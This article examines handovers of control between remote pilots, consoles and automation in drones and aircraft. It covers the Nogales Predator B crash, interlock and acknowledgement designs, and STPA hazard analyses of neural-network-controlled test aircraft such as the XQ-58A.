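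The pilot took over at 3 a.m. after what he called a normal briefing. Soon afterwards the first console froze, and he decided to move control to the second. The Border Patrol agent got up and left. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He remembered its first two items, checking that the ignition and the stability system were on, but not the third, which was to match the condition levers.

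| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control moves to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on a display |
| 03:33:15 | Camera picture disappears |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft turns left |
| 03:35:03 | Ground station loses all data from the aircraft |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The engine warning used the same tone as every other warning, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. They agreed to shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the lost-link procedure to take the aircraft up to 15,000 feet.

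Cutting the link would have been the right decision with the Global Hawk, but at Nogales it removed the crew's main means of reopening the fuel valve. The aircraft could not follow a procedure that began with a climb because its engine was off. Shortly after the technician turned off the transmitter, an instructor arrived, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had descended out of radio range. It crashed about 17 minutes after the transfer, and nobody was hurt.

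The crew had less than those 17 minutes to restart the engine, because the aircraft was switching off electrical equipment to save its battery, including the satellite system that automatic ignition depended on. But the reason the engine had stopped was visible from the pilot's seat, and the instructor found it almost at once. Checking the levers before cutting the link would have taken very little time.

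The pilot was also mistaken about the lost-link procedure, which an earlier pilot had programmed with an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, not 15,000. Air traffic controllers, too, expected the aircraft to stay at 15,000 feet, as it had before, and nobody told them which route it would follow. They closed the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground.

### Why the pilot was unprepared

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. Customs and Border Protection had verbally approved him to fly on the condition that an instructor was in the station. His instructor was in a nearby hangar, and the pilot had to telephone him. The procedure also called for someone in each seat during a transfer, ready to switch control back.

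He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, compared with 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match. His training had omitted the ground and flight exercises on handover procedures. No simulator was available, so he could not have practised the failure without risking a real aircraft.

The consoles had also become unreliable, with 16 freezes logged in just over four months. After another failure before the accident flight, a technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. This got the aircraft airborne, but the cause of the fault was still unknown. The NTSB listed the unresolved freezes, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision by Customs and Border Protection as contributing factors.

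Following the procedure would have prevented the accident, so it is fair to blame the checklist error. But the procedure relied on the pilot's memory and discipline when a frozen screen was most likely to make him hurry. He could transfer control with a lever in a position that would stop the engine, and the equipment gave no warning beforehand.

### Matching controls before a transfer

When control passes from one console to another, the new console's levers take effect wherever they were last left. If their settings differ from those on the old console, the aircraft receives a sudden, unintended change. The same problem occurs when an autopilot holding a large aileron deflection hands control to a pilot whose stick is centred.

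Software can prevent this with an *interlock*, which blocks an action until certain conditions are true. Let *c* be the setting now in effect on the aircraft and *r* the setting that the receiving console would send. For each continuous control, such as the throttle, the transfer may go ahead only if:

*|r − c| ≤ permitted difference*

If the permitted difference is 5 per cent, a throttle at 58 per cent can take over from one at 60 per cent, but a throttle at 20 per cent cannot. The display should show which lever to move and in which direction, so the pilot does not have to search for the mismatch.

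For a control that switches something on or off, the interlock should require the two settings to have the same effect, not just similar lever positions. On the Predator B, the condition lever's range ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and the fuel valve closed at about 33 per cent. Levers at 32 and 34 per cent would pass a test that allowed a 5 per cent difference, although one keeps the engine running and the other stops it.

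The interlock also needs a reliable source for *c*. At Nogales the first console had frozen, so an interlock that took its settings from that console might have used old data or blocked the transfer. The aircraft's report of its fuel valve would have been a better source, as long as the second console was receiving it.

Refusing a transfer can also be dangerous, because the pilot may be trying to leave a console that no longer works. An emergency override is reasonable if the display first shows the consequence, such as "this will stop the engine". Engineers could also avoid the refusal by keeping the aircraft's existing settings until the pilot moves each lever on the new console to match. Industrial control engineers call a changeover without a jump in settings a *bumpless transfer*. This option is especially suitable when a console freezes, because the pilot gets control at once without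 the levers' old positions taking effect.

The problem continued after the Predator B's early consoles. The AAIB investigated a delivery drone, a Phoenix Wings Orca, that shut down in flight over Warwickshire in March 2025. The drone had a remote pilot and a "safety" pilot with a separate hand controller. A software bug and a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots contributed to the shutdown, and the safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" at takeoff. The remote pilot had five hours' experience on the type, according to the copy of the report published by CHIRP, a British aviation safety body. A check before takeoff that both controllers were armed would probably have caught the mismatch.

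### What research supports

Accidents reveal missing safeguards, but they cannot establish how well a new one would work. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, looked for that evidence. They reviewed 188 publications and included 52, which covered uncrewed aircraft, crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. These described several difficulties in passing control between automation and people. The remedies fell into four groups, which would have applied to Nogales roughly as follows:

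| Remedy | Possible use at Nogales | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Interface design | A distinct alarm for engine failure | Pilots often miss indications, as on Asiana 214 |
| Training | Practising console transfers | The first officer at Nagoya had done a relevant exercise and still made the mistake |
| Design of the automation | An interlock on the fuel lever | It can block an urgent transfer or rely on bad data |
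| Organisation | An instructor in the room | The rule already existed, and people did not follow it |

Grindley and colleagues concluded that the literature was small and that researchers need to better understand the benefits of these remedies for uncrewed aircraft. If the 52 publications were divided evenly, each of the six fields would have fewer than nine, and each pairing of a field with a remedy would have about two. Evidence from other fields may not transfer well, because a remote pilot learns about the aircraft only through the link, whereas a nurse taking over from a machine can look at the patient.

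Of the four, the interlock has the strongest case when the mismatch is a known one, because it works without anyone having to notice or remember anything. It does not help a crew like WK050's, who had trouble understanding what the aircraft was doing. That problem needs a better interface or better training, and the evidence for those is less certain.

Members of the same group have since studied the operators. *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues) used interviews to identify what pilots need when they intervene in automated flight. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) studied whether experience in crewed aircraft affects operators' trust in uncrewed ones. Both questions are relevant to WK050, because a crew that distrusts a go-around is more likely to stop it. But interviews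 and trust ratings cannot replace a test of how often operators intervene wrongly and which display or training reduces those errors.

### Handing aircraft between remote operators

A long drone flight can outlast several shifts, so pilots hand over control to each other as well as to software. Alan Hobbs, who works on drones that share airspace with ordinary traffic, told Marchbank that the receiving pilot may be on another continent. The pilot who hands over may then go home, which an airline pilot cannot do in flight, so anything left out of the briefing may be hard to find out later.

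Ground stations also have more interruptions than cockpits, including from managers who walk in and offer opinions. Airlines restrict conversation below 10,000 feet to what the flight requires. Alan Hobbs suggests a similar rule for remote stations, based on the phase of flight or the time of a crew transfer rather than altitude. At Nogales, the rule could have kept the minutes around the console switch free of interruptions. However, the pilot there needed more help, so having fewer people around would not have met that need.

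Transfers become harder when each operator supervises several aircraft, because the operator may have to hand over all of them at the end of a shift. Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia, a drone manufacturer, told Marchbank that such a pilot might become almost an air traffic controller. If each briefing takes three minutes, briefing a replacement on ten aircraft takes half an hour, and the first briefing is nearly that old when the last one ends.

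Emergencies create unplanned transfers as well. Suppose that each of an operator's ten aircraft needs undivided attention 1 per cent of the time, and that these occasions are independent. The chance that at least one aircraft needs it at a given moment is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or almost 10 per cent*

During that time someone else has to supervise the other nine aircraft. A colleague who already has ten would suddenly have 19, without having followed the nine new ones. This is a premature handover caused by a problem on an aircraft the colleague may never see. The figures are invented, and assuming that problems occur independently is optimistic, because one storm or failed radio mast can affect many aircraft at once.

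Software could reduce the workload by keeping the nine aircraft on simple, predictable routes until the colleague accepts each one. The colleague would need to see each aircraft's position, fuel and faults, and what it will do if the link fails. The software should also show who controls each aircraft, since two operators in different buildings can each assume the other is in charge. A reserve operator who normally supervises nothing would have more time to take over, but employing one would reduce the savings that led the company to give each operator ten aircraft.

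## XQ-58A: a hazard analysis before a neural network flew the aircraft

Investigators usually learn why a handover failed after an aircraft has crashed. The US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron looked for weaknesses while preparing to let neural networks fly the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, in July 2023. It used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that finds hazards by examining the commands and feedback between people, software and machines. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Ryan Bowers of the squadron and John Thomas of MIT, reports that the remote pilot had no direct way to tell whether a network was flying the aircraft.

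### The four steps of STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, therefore stayed closed. The pilots expected them to open and increased engine power to stop sooner, but this pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment.

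An STPA has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "Two aircraft are too close together" is a hazard, whereas "the radar fails" is only a possible cause of one.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows every person and piece of software that controls something, with the commands each one gives and the feedback each one receives.
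3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in turn and look for situations in which it would cause a hazard.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** They examine the controller's information and its rules for making decisions. They also consider safe commands that the aircraft might fail to carry out.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to software that can abort a landing on an aircraft carrier.

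| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software continues the landing when another aircraft is in the way |
| Given | It aborts when there is too little fuel for another attempt |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It aborts when the aircraft is already too low to climb away |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops climbing before the aircraft is clear of the ship |

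Aborting a landing is normally safe but is dangerous in some situations. Leveson and Thomas therefore require analysts to state the situation in which each command is unsafe. If a command were unsafe in every situation, engineers would leave it out of the design.

### A carrier landing in which nothing breaks

In the slides, Thomas works through the second row of the table using an invented exercise about the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone. The drone normally lands itself, and a remote operator can order it to land if the software does not.

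| | Software | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | Aborts the landing when fuel is too low | Does not order a forced landing when fuel is too low |
| Information available | The drone has a large sideslip at altitude | Fuel is low, and the crosswind at the landing site is acceptable |
| Conclusion | The crosswind is too strong to land | The drone is about to land |

Sideslip means that an aircraft is moving partly sideways through the air. The software has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it estimates it from sideslip higher up. If the wind is weaker near the surface, the estimate is too high, and the software aborts immediately, before the drone has descended far enough for a better reading.

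The operator has a report that the surface wind is fine and a confirmation that the drone will land. That confirmation does not account for crosswind, and the software does not send the operator its own crosswind estimate, so the abort comes without warning. The operator's natural response is to request another landing, which the software aborts for the same reason.

Suppose the drone has 14 minutes of fuel left at the first attempt and each circuit takes six minutes. It will have eight minutes left at the second attempt and two at the third, too little for a fourth. The operator must discover the disagreement and force a landing by the third attempt. The operator would not discover the problem from low fuel alone, because they already know fuel is low and expect the drone to land.

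Thomas traces the danger to several design decisions, not to a broken part. These include using sideslip as a measure of crosswind and giving crosswind priority over fuel. The designers had also left out a direct crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant. Sending the operator the software's crosswind estimate would be an easy improvement, since the operator could then compare it with the report from the landing site.

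### How the XQ-58A passed control to a network and back

Engineers trained the XQ-58A's agents by *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. An agent received data on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and other objects nearby, and commanded roll rate, throttle and how hard the aircraft pulled up or pushed down. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone combined them.

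Bowers and Thomas assumed that an agent "could do anything at any time" rather than trying to predict its behavior. They then examined whether the surrounding protections were adequate. Runtime assurance is based on the same reasoning.

Four people took part in controlling a test. A test conductor coordinated it by voice, and a chase pilot reported weather and nearby aircraft. The remote pilot could fly the XQ-58A and turn its autonomy mode on or off. An autonomy operator loaded the agent's task and could disable the agent. The control structure implies roughly this sequence:

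1. The remote pilot enables autonomy mode on the aircraft's flight computer.
2. The agent requests control.
3. The flight computer consents and starts to accept the agent's commands. Its *command limiters* cut any command that exceeds a fixed maximum or minimum.
4. The agent flies until a person disables it, it disables itself, or the flight computer disables it for breaking a speed or altitude limit.
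5. The flight computer levels the wings and nose and steadies the aircraft at its current speed.
6. It gives control to the remote pilot.

The levelling manoeuvre protects against one form of premature handover by giving the remote pilot an aircraft that is already level. The flight computer also reports the reason for an automatic disconnection, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to work out for themselves why their autopilot had disconnected.

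The manoeuvre prepares the aircraft but does not show that the pilot is ready. Level flight may not be safe for long, either. If the agent has let the aircraft get too slow, steadying it at its current speed leaves the pilot little margin above a stall. Near the edge of the test area, flying straight could take the aircraft over the boundary.

### Three weaknesses in the protections

The first weakness was in the command limiters, which checked each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones, so they could not stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands. Suppose the limits were a roll rate of 90 degrees per second and a pull of 4 g. The limiters would allow an agent to roll at 90 degrees per second for two seconds, which would turn the aircraft upside down, and then pull 4 g towards the ground. Gravity would bring the downward acceleration to 5 g, and after one second the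 aircraft would be descending at about 160 feet per second.

The limiters could also miss a growing oscillation. An agent might command roll rates of 10 degrees per second to the right, 20 to the left, 40 to the right and 80 to the left. Each command is below the limit, but anyone who saw the sequence would recognise a problem. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. Guardrails is one such mechanism.

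The second weakness was that testers could not easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the flight computer disabled the agent. To check that the protection worked, they would have had to fly the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, a team could temporarily raise a floor of 5,000 feet to 15,000 and test it 10,000 feet above the real floor. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design.

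The third weakness concerns the handover most directly. The remote pilot could see whether autonomy mode was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was. Turning the mode on apparently let the agent request control, which it received only if the flight computer accepted the request.

| Autonomy mode | Is the agent flying? | What the remote pilot could see |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Autonomy mode off |
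| On | No | Autonomy mode on |
| On | Yes | Autonomy mode on |

A pilot who mistook the second row for the third could wait for the agent to act when no agent was flying the aircraft, much as the pilots of Asiana 214 waited for the autothrottle. The opposite mistake would also be dangerous, because a pilot who thought the agent was still waiting for consent would not expect it to manoeuvre. The control structure includes a yes-or-no signal for whether the agent is in control, but the signal seems to have gone to the autonomy operator, so the remote pilot would have had to learn this by voice. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication for the remote pilot.

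Bowers and Thomas concluded that the protections were "effective but imperfect". The team could reduce some of the risks with extra test procedures, but these tended to be heavy-handed. Because the design was already fixed, some problems got only what Bowers and Thomas called "band-aids". They therefore recommended using STPA while engineers can still change the design.

The slides summarise work that Bowers and Thomas also presented in an October 2023 paper. The slides do not show how many unsafe control actions the team found, which remedies it adopted before the flight, or whether any pilot misread the mode in July. The analysis is good evidence that the display was ambiguous, but it does not measure how often the ambiguity would mislead a pilot.

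A similar ambiguity turned up on a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320, built at 1:8.5 scale with six electric propellers. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, found that an indicator showed whether the automatic guidance system was healthy enough to take control, but not whether it had done so. Their remedy was a procedure in which the operator would switch modes expecting the guidance system not to take control, and so would be ready to keep flying. This needs no new equipment, but it relies on the operator to keep expecting a failure after many successful transfers.

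They also found a version of the Nogales problem. Someone could accidentally move the throttle while the guidance system was flying, and the new setting would take effect when the operator resumed control. The displays did not show the throttle's position. The team's precautions included noting the position before each transfer and keeping clear of the throttle during automatic flight. An interlock or a bumpless transfer would protect the aircraft even if the crew forgot these precautions, but hardware and software are difficult to change once a design has reached flight testing. McCafferty and Bumgardner cited the XQ-58A work, so their results are not a fully independent confirmation.

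### A neural-network wingman with a safety pilot aboard

The Air Force Research Laboratory used STPA before anyone had built the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman would be either the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests, or a Learjet with similar equipment. Both can carry a safety pilot, who would fly to the test area and be ready to take control throughout each test.

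The design puts several protections between the network and the aircraft:

- **A safety filter** alters the network's commands as little as possible to keep the wingman away from the leader and inside a geofence.
- **An envelope monitor** checks quantities such as speed, roll rate and angle of attack. If one passes its limit, the monitor switches control to the safety pilot.
- **The safety pilot** can order the same switch at any time. The pilot also watches for undesirable behaviour that the software does not prevent, such as flying in the leader's wake.

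The filter's limits have to sit inside the monitor's, with a buffer between the two. If the filter lets the wingman get too close to the monitor's limits, the monitor will keep handing control to the safety pilot and ending the test. Hobbs and colleagues left open how large the buffer should be.

The X-62A and the Learjet can imitate the handling of other aircraft. When the monitor trips, the safety equipment turns off the experimental system and restores the aircraft's ordinary handling. The safety pilot then flies a familiar F-16 or Learjet, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 took over an aircraft that had just begun to respond differently.

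Hobbs and colleagues planned to give the pilot much better information than the XQ-58A's remote pilot had. During the analysis, they added signals to show the network's status and plan, and whether the aircraft was using commands from the network or the pilot. This supports doing an STPA early, because adding a signal to a diagram is much easier than changing a finished cockpit.

The analysis also showed that the pilot could hand control to the software too early. If the engineer activated the network when the wingman was already too close to the leader or the geofence, there might be no command that could prevent a violation. The team therefore required a check of the starting position and a warning to the pilot if the check failed. It also decided that nobody should change the geofence unless the safety pilot was flying.

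The weakest part of the design is the assumption that the safety pilot will be ready to take over. Under one requirement, control switches to the pilot automatically if an error prevents the safety filter from correcting a command. The requirement does not mention checking the pilot's condition, even though Hobbs and colleagues list distraction, overload, disorientation and blackouts among the events that could contribute to an accident. A test engineer would also be aboard and might notice a problem, but there could be very little time to respond.

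For example, the team wanted the wingman to approach at less than 10 feet per second when it was 100 to 300 feet from the leader. At 10 feet per second, a pilot who took over at 100 feet would have about ten seconds to avoid a collision, or less given the length of the aircraft. This speed limit was a "soft" constraint. Engineers would use it to train the network, but the software would not strictly enforce it. If the filter failed at 100 feet while the wingman was closing at 50 feet per second, the pilot would have two seconds.

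Have Raider, an earlier programme on the same aircraft, used a more cautious arrangement for a conventional formation-flying controller. The safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision, while the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted. Such a trial can reveal false activations without letting the software take control from the pilot, but it cannot show how the pilot would react to a real takeover.

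### When two controllers act together

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, but a handover depends on what two parties do together. Handing control to the pilot can be safe if the agent stops flying and the pilot starts, but may be unsafe if only one of them acts. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) proposed extending STPA to controllers that collaborate, and identified nine kinds of interaction that need attention, including transfer of authority and shared authority.

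The extension examines combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give two commands, and each command is either given or not, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Analysts then look for situations in which each combination would be unsafe. They also examine the order in which commands start and stop, which matters most in a handover:

| Order | Result | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| The first controller stops before the second starts | Nobody is flying | The autothrottle on Asiana 214 stopped controlling speed and the pilots did not start |
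| The second starts before the first stops | Both are flying | Both copilots on Air France 447 moved their sticks at once |

The XQ-58A's flight computer fills the gap in the first row by flying the levelling manoeuvre after the agent stops and before the remote pilot takes control.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers with three commands each produce 2⁹, or 512, combinations, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to automate part of the search, but people must still judge which situations would make a combination dangerous.

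They also reviewed 101 interactions described in aerospace literature. On average, designs that had not entered service involved more of the nine kinds than systems already in use. The sample was not representative, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated ways of sharing control than operators have experience with.

### Would STPA have caught the 737 MAX problem?

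In a joint evaluation, specialists from aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Brazil, along with others from NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, learned STPA, tried it on real systems and compared it with existing methods. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that most participants thought STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice.

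The survey collected opinions after the accidents, when everyone knew what to look for. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the other bodies, and they gave their own views instead of official positions. The discussion of the 737 MAX ran over time, so some people missed part of it but still received the question. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook and the XQ-58A slides, so he has an interest in the method's success.

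There are better reasons to think STPA would have helped. Analysts who started with the unsafe control action "MCAS moves the tailplane nose-down when the angle of attack is normal" would soon have reached a faulty sensor as a cause. But Boeing had already considered unintended activation and relied on pilots to respond immediately.

Analyzing the pilots' actions would probably have been more useful. Another unsafe control action is "the pilots do not remove the nose-down trim in time". To explain it, the analysts would have had to consider what the pilots could see, hear and feel, which should have led them to the alerts that Boeing left out of its simulator test. Boeing might still have made the same decision, because a team confident that pilots would respond quickly could have written that they would cope.

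Thomas and Van Houdt describe a 2014 STPA of a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had already passed the standard safety assessment and flown in tests for two years. The STPA identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Other engine controls with the same intended functions later received approval without an STPA. In service, two aircraft with these controls each lost both engines because of unsafe commands of the kind the STPA had described. The software and procedure changes made after the second event matched solutions the STPA had produced years earlier.

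A problem found in advance is stronger evidence than a judgement made with hindsight. However, Thomas is again the main source for the comparison, and the account does not show how many of the other 28 or more predicted problems occurred.

The report also cites a comparison on an uncrewed aircraft with software for detecting and avoiding traffic. Separate expert teams used STPA and functional hazard analysis, a standard method that starts from the ways each function could fail. The standard method did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination and only partly covered the other four. These results support using STPA for handovers, which are a form of coordination. But at least part of the benchmark came from the STPA results, so the comparison could not fully count hazards that STPA missed.

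Regulators have not made STPA a routine part of certification. Thomas and Van Houdt found that the FAA lacked guidance for manufacturers who wanted to submit an STPA, and that its staff had too little experience to judge one. Manufacturers also have little reason to volunteer one, because a more thorough method may reveal new hazards, and reporting them could delay approval while a competitor using the older method faces fewer questions.

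### Time, cost and missing probabilities

The XQ-58A analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably with everyone in the same room. Participants should include the test team, operators, system specialists and, if possible, an STPA expert. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a leader typically needs years of experience on large projects to be qualified, and that few people at the FAA could fill the role.

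Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has proved much cheaper than traditional methods, while McCafferty and Bumgardner found that it took significantly longer than their usual analysis. They were probably comparing STPA with different methods. A full certification study can examine thousands of possible component failures, whereas a flight-test team may normally fill in a short worksheet for each hazard. McCafferty and Bumgardner spent 10 to 15 hours learning STPA, then examined 33 commands and identified 73 unsafe control actions.

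The team thought the extra time had given them a better understanding of the aircraft. Members discovered that they disagreed about how it worked. At one point they all insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, although the documentation indicated that it did. The engineer who had written the software then confirmed that the instruction was in the code but switched off. STPA could not establish whether the team had chosen the right batteries, which still required ordinary engineering calculations.

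A more serious objection is that STPA does not produce probabilities. A test team with 73 unsafe control actions and little money has to decide which to deal with first. The analysis links each one to a loss, so the team can deal with those that could kill someone before those that could lose data, but it cannot use the analysis to work out which of two potentially fatal problems is more likely.

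Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, which software and people do not. A software error occurs every time the conditions for it arise. McCafferty and Bumgardner add that with probabilities left out, team members could no longer dismiss a mistake by saying that the operator would never make it, and had to consider when he might.

A helicopter autopilot shows how a probability can be correct but measure the wrong risk. Thomas, Rose and Cummins (2024) compared a traditional analysis with an STPA of an autopilot that could hold a selected airspeed. The traditional requirement allowed no more than one runaway autopilot per billion flight hours, and the analysis concluded that loss or malfunction was "extremely improbable". At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 helicopters, each flying 500 hours a year, would have one runaway autopilot about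 every 2,000 years.

But the autopilot could endanger the helicopter even while working correctly. If the pilots pulled back to raise the nose, the autopilot could keep pushing it down to hold the selected speed. With the stick fully back, the pilots might believe they were already commanding all the available pitch, and they would get no warning that the autopilot was using some of it. This is close to what happened at Nagoya. The estimate of one failure per billion hours does not cover this case because nothing has failed.

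The reply is a convincing reason to use STPA alongside failure calculations, but some decisions about control still need numbers. Hobbs and colleagues say that designers of the wingman's safety filter must decide how many missed dangers and false alarms they can accept. In the helicopter study, Thomas and colleagues proposed that the autopilot release its speed hold when the crew makes a large, rapid or conflicting input, but they marked the thresholds "TBD" (to be determined). To set them, engineers would have to measure how pilots move the controls when they want to take over, and how often they make similar movements by accident.

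## Designs for a safer handover: acknowledgement, notice and shared control

An airline pilot who hands the controls to a colleague keeps flying until the colleague confirms that he has them, but an autopilot disconnects without waiting for confirmation. Eric Geiselman compared this to a pilot "suddenly throwing up his or her hands" and telling the copilot to fly. He and three co-authors had studied the 2009 crashes of Air France 447 and a Colgan Air flight in Buffalo, New York. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes their main proposals, which were that the autopilot should warn the pilots before it disconnects and transfer control only when the receiving pilot acknowledges it.

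### Asking before letting go

On the hypothetical flight with ice on the left wing, the pilot acknowledged the handover, but the aircraft still rolled because she didn't know how the autopilot had been using the aileron. An acknowledgement shows only that someone is ready to take the controls, so the handover request has to describe what the autopilot has been doing with them.

According to AVweb's *Autopilot Automation*, Geiselman and his co-authors found that modern cockpits poorly indicate even two of the most common autopilot modes, holding a heading and following a programmed track.

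They offered prototype displays that they thought manufacturers could build affordably with existing technology. The release describes no trial of the prototypes, so the argument for acknowledgement is based on the two accidents and the long use of a spoken exchange between pilots. That exchange works only if the giver can keep flying until the receiver answers, and software cannot always do that.

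| State of the software | If the pilot acknowledges | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| It can still fly safely | Transfer control and confirm it | Keep flying, make the alert stronger, then start a safe fallback |
| It can control only part of the flight, such as pitch | Transfer control and state what has failed | Hold what it can and keep asking |
| It can no longer fly | Disconnect with an alert | Disconnect anyway |

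The last row shows why the software cannot always wait for acknowledgement before disconnecting. Flight 447 may have fit the middle row, because the software had lost its airspeed readings but still had good pitch readings.

In the first row, the software also needs a deadline. Suppose it can fly safely for another 90 seconds, and its fallback, such as a turn away from high ground, takes 20 seconds. It can then wait up to 70 seconds for an answer before starting the turn.

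Designers have to choose in advance what the software will do if the operator doesn't respond. *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots* (Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues, 2015) describes a proposed military vehicle that could drive, take off vertically and fly. As it approached a landing site, it asked the operator to confirm the landing. If the operator didn't respond, it abandoned the landing, even if its sensors had found no obstacle. A countdown showed how much longer the vehicle would have enough energy to climb away. Abandoning a landing is a good default because the operator can try again, provided there is enough fuel.

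Dorneich and colleagues borrowed a comparison with a horse, which may slow down and try to get its rider's attention when it is unsure of the way. A helicopter can also slow down while it alerts its pilot. An airliner has to keep its speed up, so its nearest equivalent is probably to circle at a safe height.

### Asking before taking over

The same consent step can apply before software takes control from a pilot. For *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which participants flew a Rafale fighter on a mission with ground targets, refuelling and forbidden airspace. In one condition, the software recommended taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or reject this. In the others, the pilot either had no assistance or could switch on a simple autopilot.

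| Condition | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Simple autopilot | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| Software recommends a takeover | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

These averages from a preliminary study look promising, but practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants flew the conditions in the order shown in the table and then repeated them in the same order, with much the same mission each time. The recommending software could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the simple autopilot could not, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from being asked and how much from more capable software.

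Paul and colleagues would also let software take control without first requesting it in emergencies that leave the pilot too little time to decide. Auto GCAS already works this way. Designers of any such exception have to specify when it applies and tell the pilot, or she may mistake an emergency takeover for a fault.

### Predicting a handover

Acknowledgement is easier to obtain if the software asks early. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for software to predict when it will need a person. They used a self-driving car as their example. The system has four parts:

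1. **A planner** keeps a simplified model of the world, including facts such as the car's speed and actions such as changing lanes. It simulates what the driving software intends to do and looks for situations that the software could not handle reliably.
2. **A knowledge base** describes the road in *description logic*, a formal language precise enough for a program to draw conclusions from. The program checks the predicted sequence of events for dangerous patterns, then rates the danger by their number and severity.
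3. **A language generator** turns the result into a message short enough for a busy person to absorb.
4. **A model of the user** helps choose how to deliver the message, taking account of the person's experience, workload and alertness.

When the planner detects a dangerous situation, it first looks for a way to avoid it. If it finds one, no handover is needed. Otherwise, the system can ask the person to take over, and explain why, well before the software reaches its limit. If the person does not respond, the system may take control itself.

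This method would suit the iced-up cargo aircraft. Suppose the autopilot is using 40 per cent of the available aileron, its use is rising by three percentage points a minute, and it must disconnect at 85 per cent, which it will reach in 15 minutes. A planner could look for warmer air at a lower altitude. If it found none, it could warn the pilot that ice was building up on the left wing and that she would need to take over within 15 minutes and hold right aileron.

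Prediction would have helped less on Air France 447, where the speed readings failed within seconds of each other. Software might have warned that ice crystals were likely ahead, but pilots who received that warning near every storm would soon learn to ignore it. A planner will also predict a normal flight if a faulty sensor makes the aircraft's state look normal or if its model leaves out ice.

Wiehr and colleagues connected their system to a driving simulator and planned a test of four kinds of handover. Drivers busy with another task would get a beep alone, a beep with an earlier request, a beep with an explanation afterwards, or a beep with both. Comparing the four would separate the value of early notice from the value of an explanation. The paper reports no results, so it shows how software could give more notice but not how much the notice would help.

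### How much time is enough?

The time budget runs out before the harm itself, because the aircraft takes time to respond. If *T* is the time from the first usable warning to the harm, a handover is safe only if:

*T > noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + aircraft response*

The time budget is *T* minus the time the aircraft takes to respond, and the pilot's four steps have to fit within it. On Asiana 214, the aircraft needed nearly all of the 11 seconds after the low-speed alert to climb away, so the time budget was close to zero.

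The next table compares three pilots who each get a warning 25 seconds before harm. All the figures are invented.

| Seconds needed for | Flying by hand | Monitoring | Reading a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Understanding | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Deciding | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Aircraft response | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **20** | **38** |
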